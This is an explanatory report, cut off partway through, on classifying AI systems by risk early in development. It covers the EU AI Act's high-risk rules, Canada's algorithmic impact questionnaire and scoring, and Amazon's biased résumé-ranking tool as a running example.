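# Early Risk Classification of AI Systems: Whether It Helps Developers, Regulators and Users Reduce Harm

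## What early risk classification is and what it is meant to achieve

Early risk classification means assigning an AI system to a risk class, or tier, while people are still planning, designing or building it. The class determines which duties apply. A spam filter is usually in a low class, with few or no duties. A system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan is in a high class, and its maker may have to test it, document it and arrange human oversight before anyone relies on it. The European Union's AI Act sets the class by what a system is for, Canada's federal government sets it by the score on a questionnaire, and some large AI developers set it by what dangerous things a model can do. The designers of these schemes expect that early work on a few risky systems will prevent harm and cost less than checking every system or waiting for something to go wrong.

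### An applicant-ranking tool from idea to use

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to review job applicants' résumés. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people who knew the project. One of them said the goal was an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. About a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

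The AI Act did not exist then. Under a scheme like today's, somebody could have classified the tool at several points, with more information each time. In the EU, one sentence about its purpose, written at the idea stage, would nearly be enough to classify it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a nearly identical tool as a worked example: software that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and returns scores or a "top 5" is high-risk, even if recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. When the team picks its training data at the design stage, anyone who checks can see that the résumés come mostly from men. Tests before release can reveal the skew in the tool's results. An employer that buys such a tool from a vendor can also classify it at purchase.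 The New Zealand AI Forum's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* advises organisations to screen at that point, since many of them first encounter AI in software made by others.

If the tool had been classified as high-risk, the EU rules would still have allowed it, but the company would have had to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination and provide for human oversight before putting it into service.

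### The basic terms

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A set of mostly male résumés becomes one when someone trains a model on it. Risk is a narrower idea. The AI Act's definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, define it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The same résumés therefore pose little risk in software that removes duplicate applications but considerable risk in software that ranks people.

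The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it in its own work. Amazon would have been both. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. Because providers write these documents, they have some influence over their systems' risk class.

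An impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom a system may affect, how, and what somebody will do about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Reisman and colleagues proposed one for algorithms in 2018, modelled on environmental assessment. It is easily confused with a risk class, which is a label with duties attached. In the EU, a high-risk class obliges certain deployers, including public bodies, to carry out an assessment before first use. In Canada, the answers to the assessment determine the class.

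Mitigation covers any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Dropping the project counts.

### From description to reduced harm

A label on a file protects nobody. It can reduce harm only through a chain of steps, and the case for early classification rests on that chain holding:

1. Somebody describes the system: what it produces, from which data, about whom and for whose use.
2. From the description they foresee its effects, good and bad. For the résumé tool, this means asking what a model will learn from a decade of mostly male applicants.
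3. They assign a class, and they can err in two directions. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful systems that they place in the high class. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless systems that they place there too, at a cost in money, delay and lost benefits.
4. The class attaches duties to the system, such as testing for bias.
5. Somebody carries out the mitigation, which may mean postponing a launch.
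6. Harm falls, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a careless description probably leads to a careless forecast, and a conscientious team probably does well throughout. The 53% figure only illustrates how quickly the chance of overall success falls as steps are added.

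Mitigating a risk may not reduce harm. Human review is a common safeguard for hiring tools, yet *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received advice from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. An employer could have a person oversee every shortlist, meet a duty of human review on paper, and still end up with biased shortlists.

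### What developers, regulators and users stand to gain

Early risk classification appeals to developers because it can warn them while changing course is still easy. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, argue that some AI ideas are unsound before anyone writes code, because the task demands better performance than a model can realistically reach. In their example of speech recognition, moderate accuracy is enough for a voicemail transcript, whose reader can guess at the garbled words, but nowhere near enough for a court record. Comparing required with achievable performance at the idea stage lets a team pick a different task instead of having to patch a model it has already built, which sometimes makes a bias worse.

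Saxena and colleagues drew their risk factors from 774 cases, made up of 261 grouped cases of harm and about 510 widely used or industrial applications. They left out deliberate misuse. Because they knew how the harmful cases had ended, their work supports the claim that the causes were present early more strongly than the claim that a team without hindsight would have spotted them.

Early classification helps regulators decide where to spend their limited time. *Risk levels*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that most AI applications pose no particular risk and lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among them. A regulator that inspected all of these would have no time left for systems used in hiring or credit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also assumes that attention is limited, and sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences.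 It reserves assessment before deployment for urgent situations where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse. The AI Forum's advice to organisations sets a similar goal, to "triage rather than block".

"Users" covers two groups with different interests. An employer who uses a tool to rank job applicants wants to know what it is for, what it does badly and which safeguards come with it. The applicant never chose the tool and may not know it exists. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring as an example of where it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, because often nobody can find out why the system made its decision. Critics of AI acknowledged to Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult because candidates might never know that the employer had used it. Protection before harm occurs matters more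 to people who cannot easily seek redress afterwards.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early risk classification assumes that early is a good time to judge a system's risks. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic reason for doubting this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he described a "dilemma of control". People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change the technology. These two conditions are rarely met at the same time. In the early stages, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

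Collingridge's example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the damage, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on the car. A ranking tool can become hard to change in the same way, on a smaller scale. Replacing its training data is a modest job in the first month, but a much larger one after an employer has rebuilt its recruitment around the scores.

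Collingridge thought technology could be controlled, but not by predicting its effects better. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Taken strictly, this counts against early classification, which needs the kind of forecast he distrusted. Croy answers that Collingridge's remedy needs forecasts too, because keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, nobody could have predicted the air pollution from cars or estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy adds that some new technologies are easier to predict than others. The electric car of 1990 was also new, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the first cars.

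That reply seems right, so the question becomes which effects people can foresee. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, reviews several decades of mainly environmental and safety regulation. Regulators tended to control risks well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, since even a disruptive product burns known fuels and emits known pollutants. They did worse when the mechanism was unexpected, as when chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. By this test the résumé tool looks like an easy case, because sex discrimination in hiring is an old harm and a model that learns from mostly male résumés is a fairly obvious way to repeat it.

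### The objection that use decides the effects

The same article is less optimistic about technologies that open up many uses. Their risks depend on what people do with them, so controls on the technology itself may have the wrong target. Rules also tend to cover too much or too little when one name refers to many different capabilities, as the article argues "artificial intelligence" does. Taken further, this reasoning counts against early classification altogether, because if the harm comes from the use, a class assigned before the use is a legally binding guess. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) similarly argues for evaluating impacts instead of models, on the ground that the most informative fact about a deployed system is usually what happened to the people it scored or flagged.

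Hiring data give the objection some support. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, an AI recommender has first shown them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip. Across 58,765 jobs, the AI's list alone was less fair between men and women than the recruiters' own searches. The fairest lists came from recruiters who worked through the recommendations and then searched by hand. The recommender had one intended purpose, and so presumably one risk class, but the fairness of the lists varied with how recruiters used it.

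Recruiters decided when to consult the AI, often based on the job's difficulty and sector, which weakens the comparison because the jobs themselves may explain part of the difference. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the experiment in *BiasLab*, as humans working with an AI were associated with fairer lists in one setting and reproduced the AI's bias in the other.

The EU ties an AI system's risk class to its intended purpose, so two products built on the same model can fall into different classes. A class can also be provisional. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* calls for a new assessment when use expands substantially, when a system enters high-impact settings or when similar incidents cluster. These approaches work for a ranking tool, whose maker knows what it is for, but less well for a general-purpose model, whose provider cannot list everything people will do with it.

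### Four levels of evidence

People who say that an assessment "works" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level of evidence | What it would look like for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Someone did an assessment | The company has a completed form and a class on file |
| The assessment listed better risks | The form names bias from past résumés, which the team had missed |
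| The assessment changed a decision | The team replaces the data, delays the launch or drops the tool |
| The assessment reduced harm | Fewer qualified women lose out than would have without it |

Only the bottom row is outcome evidence, meaning evidence about whether harm occurred. Research on assessment methods often provides only the kinds of evidence in the rows above. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate possible uses of facial recognition and sort them by the AI Act's classes, then asked 25 practitioners for their opinion. The compliance experts among them judged 94.5% of the classifications correct. This is a good result for the quality of the lists, but it leaves open whether any team would build something different after reading one.

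Amazon's response to its discovery shows that changing a decision may not reduce harm. The company edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the people who spoke to Dastin said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models had already come to favour verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An auditor who checked only whether the finding had led to action would have recorded a success. To learn whether fewer women were losing out, the auditor would have had to compare who got through before and after the edit.

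Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Even this is hard to count as preventing harm, because Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Amazon also stopped the project without needing a legal risk class, so anyone who credits a classification scheme with such a result has to show what the scheme adds beyond what a company would have done anyway.

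The data needed for that comparison hardly exist for AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* states that there are currently no impact data at all. The EU's duties for hiring tools cannot supply any yet because they apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

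## Classes set by intended use: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Legislators judged in advance how likely whole categories of use are to cause harm, and each provider checks whether its product belongs to one of them. Nobody estimates that likelihood for an individual product, so a CV ranker gets the same class whether it was built carefully or carelessly. A provider also cannot lower the class simply by requiring human review. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that such review cannot change what a system is for.

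### Scope and definition

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world who put AI systems on the EU market, to deployers in the EU, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. For example, an American vendor that ranks applicants for a Dublin employer has to comply. Article 2 exempts military, defence and national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and systems that private individuals use for non-professional purposes.

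The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The legal deadline for classification is therefore fairly late. On the Commission's reading, a provider must assess the intended use before the system goes on sale or into service, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements from that moment. A team can legally ignore the question during design, but this would be unwise because some requirements concern training data. A team that learns a week before launch that its system is high-risk may have to start again with different data.

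Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI systems from ordinary software. The definition covers a model that learns staffing patterns from sales data, but probably not a spreadsheet that divides last year's customer numbers by a fixed ratio to get a staffing level.

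### Banned practices

The highest class consists of practices that Article 5 prohibits. The European Commission's overview page lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Systems allowed under the narrow exceptions are usually classed as high-risk, such as emotion recognition that an employer uses for medical or safety reasons.

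The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ninth ban to the AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban does not depend only on a system's intended purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system for making such images, or by selling one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Describing an image generator as a tool for artists therefore does not exempt its provider.

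Foreseeable misuse plays a smaller part in the high-risk class. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for it, but it does not normally make a system high-risk.

### High risk through product safety law

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers products regulated by the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. One of the Commission's examples is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

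The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control, and have no bearing on safety, do not count as safety components. In a lift, software that groups passengers to shorten waiting times would probably be exempt, but software that decides when the doors may close would not, because a component whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component whatever its maker calls it. On this route, the class can therefore depend on the consequences of failure as well as on the provider's description.

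The European Union also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. Equivalent rules for AI in machines are due under the separate machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

### High risk through the list of uses

Most of the disputed cases arise on the other route, through Annex III. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
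- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within these areas are high-risk, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it. Small differences in use can therefore change a system's class. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that assesses only a company's balance sheet is not. An accounting firm's tool for detecting money laundering is outside the law enforcement category if the firm uses it to meet its own legal duties, but may fall within it if the police delegate the work to the firm.

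Because the class depends on how a provider describes its system, providers may word the description to avoid the high-risk class. The European Commission tries to limit this in its draft. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service is not enough if the sales demonstration shows the system doing it. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into modules that look harmless, or into several AI agents, if together they influence a high-risk decision.

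Employers can also change a system's class. If a company uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, even though the assistant's provider has clearly ruled out hiring, Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to hand over documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The company could then have to document a model it cannot inspect. This gives a well-advised employer good reason not to try, but it also places the heaviest duties on the party that knows least about the system.

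### The exemption and the profiling exception

Some systems do something on the Annex III list without much influence on anyone's fate. Article 6(3) lets their providers out of the high-risk class if the system does one of the following:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Scoring or ranking them does not.
- **Improving finished human work.** A system may polish a text that a person has drafted, but the changes must not affect anyone's rights or position.
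- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system may flag a teacher's unusual grades so that a person can look at them again.
- **Preparing for an assessment.** A system may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, provided it does not evaluate the case.

Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Under the Commission's interpretation, a system that meets one of the article's conditions may be exempt even if some risk remains, without a separate assessment of how large that risk is. To compensate, the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and to exclude from the exemption any system that materially influences a decision.

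A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, reliability or health. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its usual recruitment decisions. This could qualify for the exemption as pattern detection, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. Many Annex III uses consist of evaluating people, so the exemption probably applies mainly to clerical tools.

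The provider decides alone whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before launch. Authorities can ask for the file, overrule the provider and impose penalties if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds from the registration form, so a buyer or researcher can look up which condition a provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies. That will make wrongful exemptions harder to count. A separate problem is that people may disagree about the right class.

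### Transparency duties

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act depend on how a system deals with people and content, whatever its risk class. So a high-risk system can also be subject to them, even though the Commission's four-level pyramid shows "limited risk" as a separate level below "high risk". Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

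A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and Article 50 also requires that applicants be told they are talking to an AI system. The scoring could unfairly deny someone a job, and applicants could mistake the chatbot for a person. Article 50 does not remove the high-risk duties, because telling applicants about the chatbot does not make its scores fair.

The two sets of duties also start at different times. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. An interviewing chatbot must already disclose that it is a chatbot, but its provider's duty under the Act to examine its data for bias does not apply for another year.

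### What a high-risk class triggers

Providers of high-risk systems must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse;
- use suitable and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give deployers clear instructions and make effective human oversight possible;
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
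- run a quality management system, assess conformity before launch and register listed systems;
- monitor the system after launch and report serious incidents.

Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for nearly all Annex III uses. Only biometric systems on that list can require assessment by an outside body.

Deployers must:

- follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight;
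- make sure that any input data they control suit the purpose;
- monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents;
- inform workers and their representatives before using it at work;
- tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for personal credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority of the results. Since the 2026 amendment, they may reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the EU's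 AI Office must supply a questionnaire template.

An ordinary private employer belongs to none of these groups. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool does not have to, even though its applicants have just as much to lose. The chain may still have to carry out a data protection assessment under other law.

### Two workplace tools

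The applicant-ranking tool is an AI system because it infers scores from CVs, and no ban applies unless it also infers emotions from interview videos. It is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, not because it is a safety component. The provider cannot use the exemption, because ranking is more than a procedural or preparatory task and judging a person's suitability is profiling.

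Some recruitment tools can fall outside the high-risk class. Software that converts CVs to a common format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without evaluating them, may be exempt because the task is preparatory. The Commission would also exempt a system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, because it influences who has a chance of getting the job.

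The shift planner is harder to classify. The simplest version predicts how many customers a shop will have each hour and how many staff it will need, and a manager decides who works when. The relevant entry in Annex III covers AI used for decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for what McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* calls "task allocation based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics". A planner that uses only data on customer flow does none of this, so it probably falls outside the list and does not need the exemption.

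Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* is more cautious, and includes shift-scheduling algorithms among the tools that the Commission treats as presumptively high-risk. The difference may lie in what the planner produces. A finished rota sets each person's hours and, for hourly workers, their pay. Setting these could reasonably count as a decision about terms of work, even if the planner has no information about the workers except their names. A provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class would be safer limiting the product to headcounts and saying so in all its materials.

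Suppose the provider adds each employee's past sales, punctuality and absences so that the planner can put the strongest team on Saturday afternoons. The planner would then be high-risk because it allocates work based on individual behaviour. It would also evaluate performance and reliability, which is profiling, so the provider could not use the exemption. Using employees' ages only to keep minors off night shifts would be harder to classify, because it involves a personal characteristic but does not evaluate the person.

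Adding a few columns of data has changed the system's class, and a provider could add them in a routine update years after its first assessment. If the shop adds the columns itself, against the provider's stated purpose, the shop may become the provider.

### Dates, guidelines and missing standards

Accounts of the 2026 amendment give different adoption dates, partly because each institution acted on a different day. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation itself 8 July. It appeared there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. High-risk duties now start on these dates:

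| Route to high risk | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The guidelines are late too. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred readers to the draft. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

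Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act sets general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, which standards are supposed to turn into tests and procedures. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, each provider has to decide for itself how much bias testing is enough. Product law lets some manufacturers of regulated products avoid an outside assessment by applying standards, but they can do so only if standards or official common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. The European Union also cited delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements, which together with the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

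Evidence on outcomes can start to accumulate in December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin to apply, but many systems will be exempt. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A vendor that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without meeting the duties. This gives the vendor a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

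The delay gives researchers sixteen more months to record how hiring tools treat applicants before the high-risk duties apply. Tools launched before the deadline could later serve as a comparison group, though a flawed one, because providers can choose to launch early. Providers' own monitoring records will be another source, but the amendment may have made them harder to study by removing the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If providers define and count harms differently, researchers won't be able to pool their figures.

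### Similar laws elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI systems as high-impact if they may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and may ask the science ministry to confirm. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 that classed systems as "high-risk" if they make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. In August 2025 it postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Because legislators changed the law before its duties applied, the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how such a class can work than as a guide to what Colorado employers must do today.

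## Classes set by a score: Canada's questionnaire and risk matrices

Canadian federal officials classify an AI system by answering a questionnaire about their project, not by looking the system up in a list of high-risk uses. Each answer adds points, and the total puts the project in one of four impact levels. Two tools with the same purpose can therefore end up in different classes, perhaps because one uses more personal data. This method makes finer distinctions than the EU's, but it only helps if the points reflect risk. A risk matrix, which combines ratings for likelihood and severity, is a simpler scoring method with some of the same weaknesses.

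### Which systems need a Canadian assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal body uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment that contributes to one. An administrative decision is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter Canada, whom the public service hires and whether a drug may go on sale.

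The directive covers systems regardless of technique, from hand-written eligibility rules to neural networks, so it includes some ordinary software that falls outside the EU's definition of AI. It does not cover private companies or systems in test environments.

### From answers to a level

The current scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated May 2026. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation:

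| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Explainability, learning during use, protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, environment, duration, reversibility |
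| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who gave advice, when, and what concerns they raised |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | |

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. At 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%. The current score divided by 169, as a percentage, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

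Points about data can outweigh points about what happens to people. A project that scored the maximum for decision and impact and zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A project that scored zero in those two areas and the maximum in the other four would have 109 points, or 64%, which is Level III. No real project looks like either, since a system that can seriously harm someone usually handles sensitive data too. But the directive describes the levels by their effects, which are moderate and probably reversible at Level II and irreversible at Level IV. A project's point total may not place it in the level that describes its effects.

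The brackets also have small gaps between them. A score of 86 points, for example, is 50.9%, which falls between Level II and Level III, and the guide doesn't include a rounding rule.

### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, testing for bias, monitoring results and offering a way to challenge decisions. Others grow with the level. In the directive's 2023 text they were as follows:

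| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert, or publication in a journal | As Level II | Two experts, or publication in a journal |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, when a decision goes against the client | As Level II | As Level II |
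| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Continuity plans | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

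The government amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft for that revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision and the two highest approvals at Levels III and IV. It proposed more requirements for the lower levels, including notice to clients and staff training at Level I and sign-off by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. According to the 2026 guide, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

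### A worked example

Suppose a federal department builds a tool that ranks candidates for public service jobs, and the department's answers to the questionnaire add up to 88 risk points. That is 52% of the possible 169, which puts the tool at Level III. A human must therefore make the final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system before it is used.

The department then adds up its mitigation points. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so it needs 62 to lower the tool's score. With 61 points the tool stays at Level III, but one more point cuts the score to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44%, and moves the tool to Level II. Under the 2023 text the department would then no longer need the deputy head's approval, training courses, a continuity plan or a human to make the final decision, but it would still need one expert review.

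The sixty-second mitigation point thus takes 13.2 points off the risk score, and the next fifteen have no further effect. It also doesn't matter much which safeguards supply the points. A department could score zero on consultations and still collect up to 67 points elsewhere, more than enough for the deduction.

Because the deduction is a percentage, it takes the most points off the riskiest projects. It would lower roughly half of the possible Level IV scores by one level, compared with a third of the Level III scores and a sixth of the Level II scores. This is odd in a scheme that is supposed to be strictest at the top, though real projects may not be spread evenly across the possible scores.

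The example assumes that the reduced score determines the level. The secretariat's guide mentions only the project's "score percentage", which could mean the raw score. The documentation for the Government of Canada's published code project, *aia-eia-js*, supports using the reduced score, because it describes the result as an assessment "combining raw impact score and mitigation score". It does not give the arithmetic, so the 80% and 15% figures come from the guide. Also, if the raw score determined the level, the deduction would have no effect on anybody's duties, and it is hard to see why the secretariat would have included it.

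### Why carrying out the required measures does not lower the level

The deduction depends on what a department reports when it completes the questionnaire. The resulting level determines which measures the directive requires. Carrying them out later does not change the level on file unless the department completes a new assessment with updated information. The guide is therefore consistent with the example when it says of these measures that "their implementation does not alter the impact level".

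But the secretariat requires every department to complete the assessment at the start of design and again before production. Some of the safeguards that earn mitigation points, such as audit trails, reasons for decisions and ways to appeal, overlap with the directive's requirements. A department could therefore start at Level III, build the safeguards, report them on the second form, score above 80% on mitigation and launch at Level II.

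A lower score is a reasonable reward for safeguards that work. But good record-keeping and privacy protection can allow a department to let a system decide alone, although neither does the job of a human decision-maker. Involving a human does not guarantee a good decision either, as the experiment with race-biased hiring advice showed. A cautious department could keep the Level III duties after its score fell, since the directive sets only minimum duties.

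### Unknown answers, closed answers and two rounds

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard earns no points, but on risk questions it makes a project look safer when officials know less about it. If the department in the example could not answer the questions that gave it four of its 88 points, its raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the tool would be at Level II even without mitigation.

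The effect is probably strongest on the first form, when the team may not have chosen its data or its model. A high level would also be most useful then, because the project is still easy to change. The rule makes early classification less sensitive but reduces false alarms. Giving unknown answers the highest score would have the opposite effect, and might put projects in Level IV only because they were half-planned. A third option would be to calculate both totals. A department whose score could be anything from 84 to 95 would then know that its level was uncertain and which questions it had to answer to determine it.

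Officials answer most scored questions by picking an option such as "moderate" or "high" impact, and any text they write explains the choice without earning points. The same selections therefore always give the same score, and the calculation is easy to follow. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a published assessment of software for recalculating unemployment benefits, shows points beside an answer. The process is also fairly quick. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an earlier online version with around 80 questions, lists a minimum time of 35 minutes.

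Choosing between closed answers such as "moderate" and "high" still takes judgement, and the people choosing usually belong to the department that wants the system. Expert review is one check on them, and under the 2024 draft, reviewers would examine the completed assessment as well as the system.

The second round is meant to confirm that the answers describe the system the team built. The guide states that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, and it also calls for later reviews, more often for systems at Levels III and IV. Departments have to publish only the final results. Outsiders can therefore see a project's final level but usually not whether it rose or fell after the first assessment, which would be useful evidence about what that assessment achieved.

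### How official reviews changed the questionnaire

The directive took effect in April 2019, and the secretariat has completed four reviews of it. The first strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance, and the second produced guidance on how to interpret them.

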